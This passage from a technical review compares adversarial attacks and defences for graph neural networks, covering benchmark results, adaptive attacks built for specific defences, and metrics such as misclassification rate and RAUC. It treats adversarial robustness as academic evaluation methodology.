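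L1D-RND came last of the seven attacks against undefended models on homophilic graphs, with an average rank of 6.27. The results for defended models were very different. The next table gives the percentage of Cora targets that three models misclassified after two changes in the evasion setting.

| Attack | GCN | GRAND | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 22.5 | 63.5 | 9.7 |
| FGA | 46.1 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
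| Nettack | 49.6 | 30.0 | 13.1 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| PR-BCD | 53.9 | 21.7 | 13.3 |
| SGA | 44.7 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| GOttack | 49.3 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| Average | 44.9 | 25.7 | 12.2 |

On average across the seven attacks, GRAND removes almost half of the GCN's errors. But an attacker would choose L1D-RND, and under that attack GRAND makes more errors than the undefended GCN makes under any of the seven. A test with only the six published attacks would have put GRAND's highest error rate at 30%, less than half its rate under L1D-RND. The same reversal occurs on Citeseer but not on PubMed.

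Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND was the most damaging attack on defended models in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The 45 settings combine three graphs, five budgets and only three of the nine defences. GRAND probably accounts for much of the total, since L1D-RND was the best attack on it in 13 of 15 evasion settings. L1D-RND ranked second or third on average against RUNG, GCORN and GARNET, but was last against ElasticGNN, Jaccard-GCN and RGCN. Nettack had the best average rank over the defences on homophilic graphs.

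The choice of hubs offers a partial explanation. A GCN gives little weight to neighbours with many links. In the example at the start, the false neighbour had two other links and a weight of 1/4 in the sum, whereas a hub with 99 other links would have a weight of about 0.05. Perturbations optimised on a GCN therefore tend not to use hubs, so testing a defence only against such perturbations doesn't show how it handles links to hubs. GRAND mixes features over as many as eight steps, so a link to a hub may connect the target to a large part of the graph. Ngo and colleagues also suspect that hubs play a role, as does the design of defences for more sophisticated attacks, but their experiments do not establish the cause for GRAND.

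L1D-RND was more informative than a completely random attack would have been. It did more damage than random edge changes in 84% of settings, and 13.4 points more on average against GRAND. It takes almost no compute to run, so there is little reason to leave it out of a test.

### Heterophilic graphs

On heterophilic graphs, the ranking of the attacks changed completely. When limited to one change on Squirrel, Nettack flipped only 1.9% of targets on an undefended GCN, while PR-BCD flipped 69.9%. Testing with Nettack alone would have made the undefended model look almost perfectly robust. FGA was the best attack overall on these graphs, with an average rank of 1.92.

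Averaged over all attacks on undefended models, one change flipped 34.0% of targets in heterophilic graphs and 27.8% in homophilic ones. With five changes, the order reversed, to 46.9% and 52.2%. However, the two groups also differ in density. Chameleon has roughly 30 links per page and Squirrel roughly 80, compared with fewer than four per node in Cora, so extra changes are a much smaller part of a node's neighbourhood in Chameleon and Squirrel. Separating the effects of homophily and density would require a homophilic and a heterophilic graph at each density.

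The defended models had lower rates on heterophilic graphs (16.1% with one change and 23.3% with five) than on homophilic graphs (20.1% and 40.8%). Ngo and colleagues suggest that edges matter less where neighbours are dissimilar. However, a single change harmed the undefended models more on heterophilic graphs, which does not fit that explanation. Another possibility is that the defences discard or ignore many of the edges.

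The clearest case is GNNGuard, which has a misclassification rate of zero on Chameleon. Its filter relies on real neighbours having similar features, which is often untrue on Chameleon, so it removes the real edges along with the false ones. With no edges left, GNNGuard behaves like an MLP, and its misclassification rate would be zero even if it classified only 50 test nodes correctly. It would count as a success only if it were more accurate than an MLP on clean data, which is unlikely without edges.

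GNNGuard's rate is zero in poisoning as well as evasion. It retrains after every poisoning attack, so retraining by itself caused no errors there. RUNG had poisoning rates between 7% and 16% on Chameleon with one change, so it must still use some edges in training, even though its evasion rates of about 1% are close to GNNGuard's zero.

On Squirrel, GNNGuard's rate was 35.73% under five of the seven attacks, whether they made one, two or three changes, and in both evasion and poisoning. Because the rate did not vary across these attacks or with the budget, it cannot reflect the strength of the attack. Something else must be flipping the same predictions each time, perhaps an effect of the pruning step on any altered graph.

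Part of the paper's appendix wrongly treats lower misclassification rates on heterophilic graphs as worse performance. It says that GRAND deteriorates because its rate falls from 19.05% on homophilic graphs to 3.33% on heterophilic ones, and it criticises RUNG on the same grounds. But a lower misclassification rate is better for the defence, which is why the main text names RUNG the best defence on heterophilic graphs. GRAND's rate falls by 15.7 percentage points, or about 83%, not the 471% given in the appendix.

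GNNGuard's failure comes more from its measure of similarity than from the idea of filtering edges. In *GNNGuard* (2020), the paper that introduced the defence, Zhang and Zitnik also tried a version that compares the structure of the network around each node instead of the node's features. They tested it on an artificial heterophilic graph, a cycle with house-shaped patterns attached, in which a node's class was its position in the structure. This version kept 77.5% accuracy, 19.2% better than the strongest competitor. However, the graph suited the measure perfectly, and a user with a real graph would have to know in advance which kind of similarity connected nodes share.

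### What can run on a large graph

Nearly all results come from Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The larger ogbn-arxiv is still small by industry standards, yet only three of the seven attacks completed the tests on it, and only against an undefended GCN and GraphSAGE. The table gives percentage misclassification rates in the evasion setting. The times are for one target and one change, and exclude preparing the surrogate.

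| Attack | Time per target | GCN, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GraphSAGE, 1 change | GraphSAGE, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 0.5 seconds | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
| PR-BCD | 13 seconds | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| L1D-RND | 0.1 seconds | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| GOttack | 10 minutes | too slow | | | |
| Nettack | 21 minutes | too slow | | | |
| FGA and PGD | out of memory | | | | |

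Nettack takes 21 minutes per target, so one set of 50 targets with a single change takes more than 17 hours. SGA avoids both the long runtime and the memory problem because it searches only near the target.

SGA clearly beat PR-BCD, whereas Geisler and colleagues found the opposite on the same graph. Their PR-BCD attacked the victim directly with a budget proportional to degree, while the benchmark's version attacked a surrogate with a fixed number of changes. The benchmark's version also seems to have searched poorly. On GraphSAGE its rate dropped from 24.7% with two changes to 22.0% with three, and L1D-RND beat it at every budget above one. Its low figures are therefore weak evidence that either model is robust at this scale.

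Ngo and colleagues tested none of the nine defences on ogbn-arxiv. GNNGuard, at least, can be run with less computation. Its original code compares every pair of nodes, but *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* gives a version that compares only nodes already joined by an edge, about 1.2 million pairs. Running that version against SGA would show whether GNNGuard's low rates on Cora also hold on ogbn-arxiv, which has sixty times as many nodes.

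## Designing an adaptive attack against a particular defence

The GCN-based perturbations in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues may include edges that a particular defence deletes or ignores, and each of these wastes part of the budget. An adaptive attack spends the budget only on changes that get past the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues built one for each of their seven defences and turned the experience into a six-step method:

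1. Work out how the defence operates. A defence that deletes edges before training needs a different attack from one that changes the training loss.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses. Perturbations computed for a related model are quick to try, and so is greedy brute force.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself, first FGA and then a stronger one. For poisoning, the gradients should pass through training.
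4. Repair the gradients. If a component of the defence gives no gradient or an unstable one, the attacker stabilises it, replaces it with a smoother stand-in or leaves it out.
5. Adjust the loss so that a higher value means more damage. Besides the margin and the tanh margin, the attacker can use the probability margin, which compares class probabilities instead of raw scores.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps, the step size and the optimiser.

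How a defence works often suggests how to attack it. If a defence adds terms to its training loss, for example, the attacker can add the same terms to the attack loss to cancel their influence.

### Meta-PGD

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues combined PGD and Metattack in Meta-PGD. It keeps a matrix $P$ of fractional changes, in which a positive entry adds part of a missing edge and a negative entry removes part of an existing one. Each step updates the matrix as follows:

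$$P^{(t)} = \Pi_\Delta\Big(P^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t\,\nabla_{P}\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(P)}(A+P,\,X),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient is taken at $P^{(t-1)}$, $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and $\theta(P)$ are the weights after training on the graph $A+P$. Since these weights depend on $P$, the attack has to differentiate through training, as Metattack does.

The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ finds the nearest matrix that respects the budget:

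$$\Pi_\Delta(P) = \arg\min_{\hat P}\; \|\hat P - P\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A+\hat P \in [0,1]^{n\times n}, \;\; \sum_{i,j} |\hat P_{ij}| \le 2\Delta$$

The clipping, shrinking and final sampling work as in PGD, except that removals now have negative values, which shrink towards zero. With a budget of one change, an addition of 0.8 and a removal of −0.6 become 0.6 and −0.4.

Starting from $P = 0$ sometimes caused the search to stall, so Mujkanovic and colleagues often started from a perturbation that had worked on another model. For Meta-PGD, they used a smaller step size than for PGD (0.01 instead of 0.1) and capped the size of the gradient, even against an undefended GCN. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case.

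### Jaccard-GCN: search among the edges that pass the filter

Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose endpoints have a Jaccard similarity at or below a threshold $\epsilon$, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. For two papers in a citation graph, this similarity is the number of words that occur in both divided by the number that occur in at least one.

In this invented example, the target and four papers on other topics contain 20 words each, and the threshold is 0.03. The target's margin is 1.2, and the damage column shows how much each new edge would lower that margin in a GCN without the filter. For simplicity, these effects are additive.

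| New neighbour | Words in common | Jaccard similarity | Damage without the filter | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | no |
| B | 1 | 1/39 ≈ 0.026 | 0.9 | no |
| C | 2 | 2/38 ≈ 0.053 | 0.8 | yes |
| D | 4 | 4/36 ≈ 0.111 | 0.6 | yes |

With a budget of two edges, plain Nettack picks A and B. These would change the target's predicted class on an undefended GCN, but Jaccard-GCN deletes both edges and still classifies the target correctly. The adaptive version considers only C and D, which together lower the margin by 1.4, enough to change the prediction.

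Mujkanovic and colleagues changed Nettack in this way, and they restricted greedy brute force to the same edges to save time. Gradient attacks needed no change. When the filter deletes an edge regardless of its weight, the gradient for that edge is zero, so the attack does not favour it.

The restriction does little to hinder the attacker, because papers often share a few words. If each paper's 20 words were drawn at random from Cora's vocabulary of 1,433, about a quarter of all pairs of papers would share at least one. With a threshold of zero, an attacker would still have hundreds of possible neighbours for each target. In the experiments, the filter forced the attacker to pick different edges, but the strongest attacks on Jaccard-GCN still linked nodes of different classes about as often as attacks on the undefended GCN did.

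The same approach works on ogbn-arxiv, a much larger graph. Its features are continuous, so Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of the defence that uses cosine similarity. This version resisted a non-adaptive attack somewhat, but it did slightly worse than a plain GCN under an adaptive PR-BCD attack. They ran this test with only one random seed.

### SVD-GCN: replace the step with unusable gradients

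A symmetric matrix is a sum of terms $\lambda_k v_k v_k^\top$, where the $v_k$ are its eigenvectors and the $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalues. SVD-GCN forms its low-rank approximation by keeping the $r$ terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues and discarding the rest, including most of what Nettack adds.

An attacker could try to differentiate through this step, but the gradients are very unstable because the derivative of an eigenvector involves dividing by differences between eigenvalues, which can be tiny. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each edge change would remain after the approximation, without recomputing the eigenvectors.

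Their estimate treats each row of the adjacency matrix as a point in space. The low-rank step projects these points onto the space spanned by the $r$ main eigenvectors, using the matrix

$$Q = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

Adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ moves point $i$ by one unit along axis $j$. After projection, the share of this movement that remains along axis $j$ is $Q_{jj}$. The edge also moves point $j$ along axis $i$, so the attack averages the two shares:

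$$W_{ij} = \frac{Q_{ii}+Q_{jj}}{2}, \qquad \text{LRA}(A+\delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The attacker computes LRA$(A)$ and $W$ once from the clean graph. The gradient for an edge change is then the ordinary GCN gradient multiplied by the fixed number $W_{ij}$.

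A small graph shows why this helps. Suppose a hub has four neighbours with no other links, and four more nodes form two separate pairs. The two largest eigenvalues in absolute value are 2 and −2, and both belong to the hub and its neighbours. With $r = 2$, the score $Q_{jj}$ is 1 for the hub, 0.25 for each of its neighbours and 0 for the nodes in the pairs. An edge between the two pairs has an estimated weight of 0, and the real low-rank step removes it. An edge from the hub to a node in one of the pairs has an estimated weight of 0.5, while the real step gives it a weight of about 1.17. The estimate is too low, but it correctly ranks this edge above the other.

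The approximation assumes that the main eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction after the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this held in practice, and suggest that changes along the main eigenvectors should make those directions more dominant. In their derivation, they also describe the adjacency matrix as positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This is wrong for any graph with edges and no self-links, as the eigenvalue of −2 in the example shows. The method still works because the projection uses only the directions of the eigenvectors, not the signs of the eigenvalues.

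The scores $Q_{jj}$ add up to $r$. With a rank of 50 on the 2,485 nodes of Cora ML, they average only 0.02, so a typical added edge loses almost all its effect and plain Nettack fails. But the main eigenvectors usually have a few large entries, so a few nodes have much higher scores. The greedy search drops every edge with a weight below 0.2. Any remaining edge must have at least one end with a score of 0.2 or more, and at most 250 nodes can have such a score. The adaptation of Nettack adds $\log W_{ij}$ to Nettack's score for each edge, which heavily penalises edges the defence would filter out.

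The resulting attacks connected high-degree nodes and changed the broad pattern of the graph more than its fine detail. SVD-GCN keeps the broad pattern, so the harmful edges survived, and accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% at a budget of 2%. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the broad pattern. The observation behind the defence, that attacks mainly affect fine detail, therefore holds for particular attacks but not for harmful perturbations in general.

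### ProGNN: attack several trained models at once

ProGNN learns a new graph together with the model, under several constraints. No single insight was enough to break this combination, and Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the work of breaking it as engineering and tinkering.

One attack on ProGNN used PGD to perturb the graph against a model trained on the clean graph. When ProGNN was then retrained on the perturbed graph, the attack worked only if retraining used the same random seed, which determines the initial weights and the other random choices in training. PGD had found edges that harmed one particular trained model, and a different seed produced a model without the same weaknesses. A plain GCN was also somewhat sensitive to the seed, but the tuned version of ProGNN was especially so. Perhaps this is because ProGNN's weights affect the graph it learns, which in turn affects the weights,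 so small initial differences can grow.

A real attacker wouldn't know the defender's seed. If Mujkanovic and colleagues had stopped here and tested with new seeds, ProGNN would have looked robust. Instead, they trained several auxiliary models on the clean graph with different seeds and had PGD use one of them, chosen at random, at each step. On average, the attack then follows the gradient of the mean loss over all these models:

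$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla_P\, \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta_s}(A+P,\,X),\,y\big)$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ are the weights of the auxiliary models. Suppose one edge raises the loss by 3.0 on the first model but by only 0.2 and 0.1 on two others, while another edge raises it by about 1.6 on all three. An attack on the first model alone prefers the first edge, although its average effect is only 1.1. An attack on all three prefers the second edge, which is more likely to harm a fourth model that the attacker has never seen. In the experiments, this largely made up for not knowing the seed.

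Training several ProGNN models takes a lot of computation because of the nuclear norm, a penalty on the sum of the matrix's singular values that keeps the rank low. Mujkanovic and colleagues left this penalty out of the auxiliary models, and the attack was no weaker. They also left it out when computing gradients through training, because it isn't differentiable. PGD sometimes failed to reach a high loss until they restarted it from random points. Meta-PGD stalled quickly, so they started it from a perturbation it had found for a plain GCN. They needed all these measures together to attack ProGNN successfully.

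### Simplify for the search, restore for the score

The other four defences also needed changes for at least some of the attacks:

| Defence | Obstacle | Change during the search |
|---|---|---|
| RGCN | Unstable numbers when gradients pass through training | Raise a stabilising constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| GNNGuard | Division by tiny numbers, and a threshold that can block gradients | Raise a constant from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and move the threshold to a point where it no longer blocks them |
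| GRAND | Random blanking of features makes the gradients noisy | Use the same random seed in every round and start Meta-PGD from a perturbation found for ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | No gradient for nodes that are not yet neighbours | Compute distances to all nodes and remove the cut-off that keeps only 64 links per node |

The advice to remove thresholds applies to GNNGuard's later layers and Soft-Median-GDC because they compare representations that change as the attacker alters the graph. An edge that looks useless early in the search may become useful later, and the attack needs a nonzero gradient to detect this. With Jaccard-GCN, zero gradients helped the attacker because Jaccard similarity depends only on the features, so an edge attack can't change which edges pass the filter.

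These changes apply only while the attacker searches for a perturbation. For the final score, Mujkanovic and colleagues apply the perturbation to the unmodified defence, so SVD-GCN again uses its exact low-rank step and ProGNN trains with every penalty in place. Otherwise, a low score might only show that the simplified model is weak.

An evaluator can search for a perturbation by any method, including one that crudely simplifies the defence, as long as the final accuracy is measured on the intact defence. If the perturbation stays within the budget, that accuracy is a valid upper bound on worst-case robustness. A bad approximation only weakens the attack and can't make the result unfair to the defence.

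The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and the first on SVD-GCN three days. Mujkanovic and colleagues give no figures for the other defences, but they say reusing adjustments from earlier attacks can quickly break even difficult ones. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should first make a reasonable effort to break it. Three days is short compared with the time needed to develop and publish a new method.

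### Adaptive in name only

Before this study, "All You Need Is Low (Rank)", the paper that introduced SVD-GCN, tested the defence with an adaptive attack. The attack collected Nettack's edge changes in a matrix, replaced the matrix's main singular vectors and values with those of the clean graph, and added the result to the graph, so that the changes would survive the low-rank step. This produced a dense matrix of fractional edge weights, which an attacker who can only flip a limited number of edges could not create. Even with this unfair advantage, the attack did less damage than the one by Mujkanovic and colleagues. It modified a finished Nettack perturbation, whereas their attack used knowledge of the defence to choose which edges to change.

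Access to the defended model isn't enough to make an attack strong either. When Mujkanovic and colleagues gave Nettack the defence's weights instead of a surrogate's, the attack rarely improved. Restricting the attack's search to edges that would pass the defence's filter made it much stronger. Other attacks were also weaker without the repairs described above. Geisler and colleagues had run properly adaptive tests of Soft-Median-GDC by applying greedy gradient attacks and PGD directly to it, but the later attacks lowered its measured robustness further.

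The name of an attack can also mislead. Many papers state only that they used PGD, and Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that this almost always means running PGD on a plain GCN and then transferring the perturbation to the defence. Readers should check whether a paper states which model supplied the gradients.

### How recent papers test their defences

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the tests still vary, although they are too few to represent the field. *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for deleting suspicious edges. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for GNNs that users adapt to a new task without retraining. RGDM, the defence by Wang and colleagues, adds artificial labelled nodes to the attacked graph.

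| Defence | What the attacker knows about it | What the attack tries to damage | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCES | Nothing | Standard models | None beyond ordinary transfer |
| GPromptShield | Nothing | Four older defences | Part of step 2 |
| RGDM | The whole method | The classifier trained on the enlarged graph | 1, 3 and part of 4 |

KCES gives each edge a score based on a measure of complexity:

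$$\text{KC}(i,j) = \big|\,\text{GKC}(H) - \text{GKC}(H_{-(i,j)})\,\big|, \qquad \text{GKC}(H) = \frac{2\,\hat y^\top H^{-1} \hat y}{N}$$

The matrix $H$ compares the averaged features of all $N$ nodes, $H_{-(i,j)}$ is the same matrix after removing the edge between $i$ and $j$, and $\hat y$ are pseudo-labels from a clustering algorithm. The defence deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Jia and colleagues describe the score as independent of specific attack strategies, partly because Metattack increased the number of high-scoring edges in one of their experiments. However, plain Nettack similarly favoured the edges that Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN remove.

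The evaluation of KCES used Metattack, Nettack, DICE, random changes and MINMAX, a gradient-based attack. All of these altered the graph before the defence began, and none took KCES's score into account. On PubMed, after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, a GCN had 46.1% accuracy and KCES had 86.5%. But in the same test SVD-GCN reached 82.8% and Jaccard-GCN 84.2%. A test in which SVD-GCN does this well can't show whether KCES would withstand an attack designed for it.

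An obvious first attempt, as with Jaccard-GCN, would be to compute the scores with the published formula and add only harmful edges that rank too low for deletion. The scores depend on the whole graph, so the attacker would have to recompute them as the attack proceeds. A second attack could exploit the absolute value in the formula, which gives an edge a high score if removing it changes the complexity a lot in either direction. The attacker could try to raise the scores of genuine, useful edges so that the defence deletes them. Neither attack is certain to work, but both would be more informative than a sixth standard attack.

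GPromptShield starts with a GNN trained on clean graphs and keeps its weights fixed. To adapt the GNN to a new graph, it learns a few vectors, called prompts, and adds them to the features of nodes that look suspicious, such as those that have few neighbours or differ from their neighbours. A second version trains an MLP on a few labelled nodes and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels for learning the prompts.

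Song and colleagues correctly define an adaptive attack as one by an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. But to test GPromptShield, they reuse perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had computed against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. These attacks were adaptive for those four defences, but they are transfer attacks for GPromptShield, because no one optimised them against its prompts, thresholds or fixed GNN. On Cora ML, with ten labelled nodes per class and one of the two pre-trained models, the MLP-based version of GPromptShield had between 66% and 68% accuracy on the four sets of graphs, while none of the older prompt methods exceeded 55%. That is a good result for a first test, but it is little evidence of how GPromptShield would perform against an attacker who knows its design.

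A stronger test looks feasible. The attacker could keep harmful edges away from nodes that the defence would flag, or run Meta-PGD through the prompt training. The defence leaves the main GNN fixed and trains only a few vectors and a small output layer, so Meta-PGD's gradients should take less compute than usual.

The paper's theorem can't replace such a test. It states that, under certain conditions, some set of prompts exactly restores the output the model gives on the clean graph. The proof treats the GNN as linear and inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt. The inverse exists only if there are as many different prompts as nodes, but the method uses only a handful. Even a correct proof that good prompts exist would not show that the defence finds them on an attacked graph.

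The evaluation of RGDM comes closest to following the six steps. The attacker knows the generator of artificial nodes, the mechanism for ignoring suspicious edges, the penalty on high rank and the final classifier. Wang and colleagues run Metattack on the enlarged graph, including the edges of the artificial nodes. In a second version, the gradients also pass through the mechanism for ignoring edges, which makes yes-or-no decisions. In line with step 4, the attack uses the real decisions to compute the loss and replaces them with a smooth curve to compute gradients.

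The table shows accuracy (%) with SG-GSR, an existing robust GNN, as the final classifier. All attacks change the same number of edges, 25% of the original total. The standard attack changes the graph before RGDM adds its nodes.

| Data set | SG-GSR, standard | SG-GSR, adaptive | RGDM, standard | RGDM, adaptive | RGDM, adaptive through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 | 74.8 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
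| Citeseer | 72.7 | 69.5 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 86.3 |

The second version of the attack did more damage to RGDM on every data set, so the repaired gradients were useful. But the adaptive test lowered the accuracy of SG-GSR alone more than it lowered RGDM's. On Cora, SG-GSR lost 3.0 points and RGDM lost 1.3, which more than doubled RGDM's lead. An attack designed against RGDM would normally narrow that lead. The artificial nodes may make the classifier harder to attack, or the attack may have missed the weaknesses specific to RGDM. The baseline is also hard to interpret. Its accuracy on Cora fell again, to 74.5%, when the attack went through RGDM's edge-selection mechanism, which SG-GSR alone doesn't contain.

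A bigger problem is that the adaptive test runs the attack after RGDM has generated its nodes. This gives the attacker access to the artificial nodes, but the generator, the most important part of the defence, has apparently learned from a clean graph. A real poisoning attacker would alter the original graph first, choosing changes that make the generator produce misleading nodes.

Wang and colleagues note that their gradients may not cover the generator's random sampling, and that tests at one budget don't establish immunity to other adaptive attacks. For the adaptive test, they describe only one base attack and no comparison of different losses or attack settings, so steps 5 and 6 remain open.

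Attacking the generator's training would take a lot of computation, but some shortcuts from the earlier cases might reduce it. As with GRAND, the attacker could fix the random seed so that the sampling noise stays the same from step to step. As with ProGNN, the attacker could train several simplified generators and look for edges that worsen the results of all of them. The final score would still have to come from the complete RGDM, trained from scratch on the perturbed graph with a new seed.

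## Scoring defences across budgets, with results for seven defences

An evaluation produces one accuracy for each combination of defence, attack and budget, which can mean hundreds of numbers. Readers want a ranking, or at least one figure per defence. The usual figures are the accuracy at a chosen budget, the share of correct predictions that the attack flips, and the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. The choice of figure can change which defence ranks first.

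### Accuracy at one budget

Adversarial accuracy at a single budget is the easiest score to read. The thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to compare defences against edge attacks. Each of its three attacks may change 10% of the edges, and a table gives every model's accuracy with a standard deviation.

Testing at one budget can mislead because the accuracy curves of two defences can cross. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GARNET misclassified 18.9% of targets and ElasticGNN 23.4% with one change per target, averaged over all attacks on the three citation graphs. With five changes, the rates were 45.2% and 43.9%, which puts ElasticGNN slightly ahead. One budget is enough if the evaluator knows roughly how many edges a real attacker could change, but few papers have such an estimate.

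Averaging over models carries a similar risk. The leaderboard of *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) lists two averages for each attack, one of the accuracies of ten defences and one of only the three highest accuracies. An attack that greatly reduces the accuracy of weak defences but hardly affects the best ones looks strong by the first average and weak by the second.

### The share of correct predictions that flip

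Ngo and colleagues count errors only among nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. This separates the damage done by the attacker from the errors the model makes anyway, but it can also hide a loss of clean accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 test nodes:

| | Correct before | Flipped by the attack | Misclassification rate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85 | 17 | 20% | 68 |
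| Model 2 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 54 |

Model 2 has half the misclassification rate, yet its user gets 14 fewer correct answers under attack and 25 fewer without one. If the attack does not accidentally correct any wrong predictions, the two scores are related by

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{misclassification rate})$$

so a paper that reports the rate together with clean accuracy loses nothing. The conversion works only if the targets are all the correctly classified test nodes or a random sample of them. It fails for Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, which picks most targets for their unusual margins or degrees.

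Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, study how a model's initial weights affect its robustness. They use the difference between clean and attacked accuracy as a score, arguing that attacked accuracy alone can mislead because the initial weights also affect clean accuracy. That is true, but the difference, like the misclassification rate, favours the less accurate model. It is 6 points for model 2, the less accurate one, and 17 for model 1.

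### The envelope and the area above an MLP

Mujkanovic and colleagues run several attacks at each budget and keep the lowest accuracy. They call the resulting curve the envelope. In this invented example, two attacks target the same model:

| Budget (% of edges) | Attack X | Attack Y | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Attack X does more damage at a 5% budget and attack Y at 10%, so the envelope uses X's result at 5% and Y's at 10%. Mujkanovic and colleagues also test each defence on the perturbations they computed against the other defences, but these rarely lower the curve by much.

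They then condense the envelope into one number, the relative area under the curve (RAUC). This is the area between the envelope and the accuracy of an MLP, up to the budget where the two meet:

$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the envelope, interpolated linearly between the tested budgets, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the envelope falls to that accuracy. Beyond $b_0$, a user would do better to discard the edges and use the MLP, so any further drop in the defence's accuracy hardly matters.

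Suppose the MLP in the example has an accuracy of 0.64. Between budgets of 5% and 10%, the envelope falls by 0.024 per percentage point. It has to fall by 0.06 to reach the MLP, which takes 2.5 points, so the curves cross at 7.5%. The area is

$$\frac{0.18+0.06}{2}\cdot 5 \;+\; \frac{0.06 \cdot 2.5}{2} \;=\; 0.600 + 0.075 \;=\; 0.675$$

in units of accuracy times percentage points of budget. With attack X alone it would have been 0.729, and with attack Y alone 0.856.

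Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the area so that an MLP scores 0% and a model with perfect accuracy at every budget scores 100%. A perfect model's accuracy never falls to the MLP's, so its area depends on where the budget axis ends. If the axis ends at 15%, the largest budget in their global tests, the perfect area is $0.36 \cdot 15 = 5.4$ and the example scores 12.5%. A different endpoint would change this percentage but not the ratio between two models' scores on the same graph, as long as both models fall below the MLP before that endpoint. A low RAUC is therefore normal and does not mean the model classifies few nodes correctly.

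Unlike the misclassification rate, RAUC accounts for clean accuracy. GNNGuard had a perfect misclassification rate on Chameleon because it removed every edge, but its RAUC there would be about zero if it is no more accurate than an MLP.

However, small shifts in accuracy change the area considerably. If the example's envelope were two points higher at every budget, the area would grow by 23%, even though the attacker would flip the same number of nodes. If the MLP were two points more accurate, the area would shrink by 21%. A badly trained MLP therefore inflates every defence's score. For feature attacks, which also affect an MLP, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation as the reference because it ignores features.

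For local attacks, the paper uses the plain area under the whole curve, up to a budget of 200% of the target's degree. Its attacks flip the prediction for nearly every target within that budget, so the area measures how quickly predictions flip as the budget grows.

### What adaptive attacks did to the seven defences

In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues used these scores to compare the seven defences described at the start with an undefended GCN. They chose the defences before running any experiments and reported results for all of them. They tested each defence against global and local attacks, in both evasion and poisoning settings, on Cora ML and a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes. For each graph they drew five random splits, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks were tested on 120 target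 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, the lowest with one neighbour and the highest with 15 to 25.

For comparison, they also ran the kind of test that most papers use, computing perturbations on a GCN with ordinary settings and transferring them to the defences. They used Nettack in the local case. In the global case they used whichever attack was strongest against the GCN at each budget, so this test was probably somewhat harder than the usual one.

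Many defences did poorly with their original hyperparameters. To avoid dismissing a good idea because of bad settings, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence to be more robust to the adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way, for example by widening its hidden layer from 16 to 64 units and doubling the penalty on large weights. Tuning helped most models substantially, but not GNNGuard or, on Cora ML, Soft-Median-GDC.

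Replacing the transferred perturbations with adaptive attacks reduced the area by 40% on average, but the drop in accuracy at a given budget can be much smaller. In the worked example, suppose that a transfer attack lowers accuracy in a straight line from 0.82 and reaches the MLP's accuracy at a budget of 12.5%. The area is then 1.125, and the adaptive attack's area of 0.675 is 40% smaller. At a budget of 5%, however, accuracy is 0.748 under the transfer attack and 0.70 under the adaptive attack, a difference of less than five points. At 10% the difference is twice as large, and the model is still more accurate than the MLP under the transfer attack but less accurate under the adaptive attack.

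Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the original papers overstated robustness by roughly 40%. That figure compares two tests within their own experiments, not their results with the published ones, and it is an average over very different cases.

SVD-GCN was the most extreme case. In the two global tests on Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 24% with a budget of 2.5% of the edges and to 9% with a budget of 5%. The second result is worse than random guessing, which would give about 14% because Cora ML has seven classes. Against an attacker who knew about the low-rank step, a user would have been much safer with no defence.

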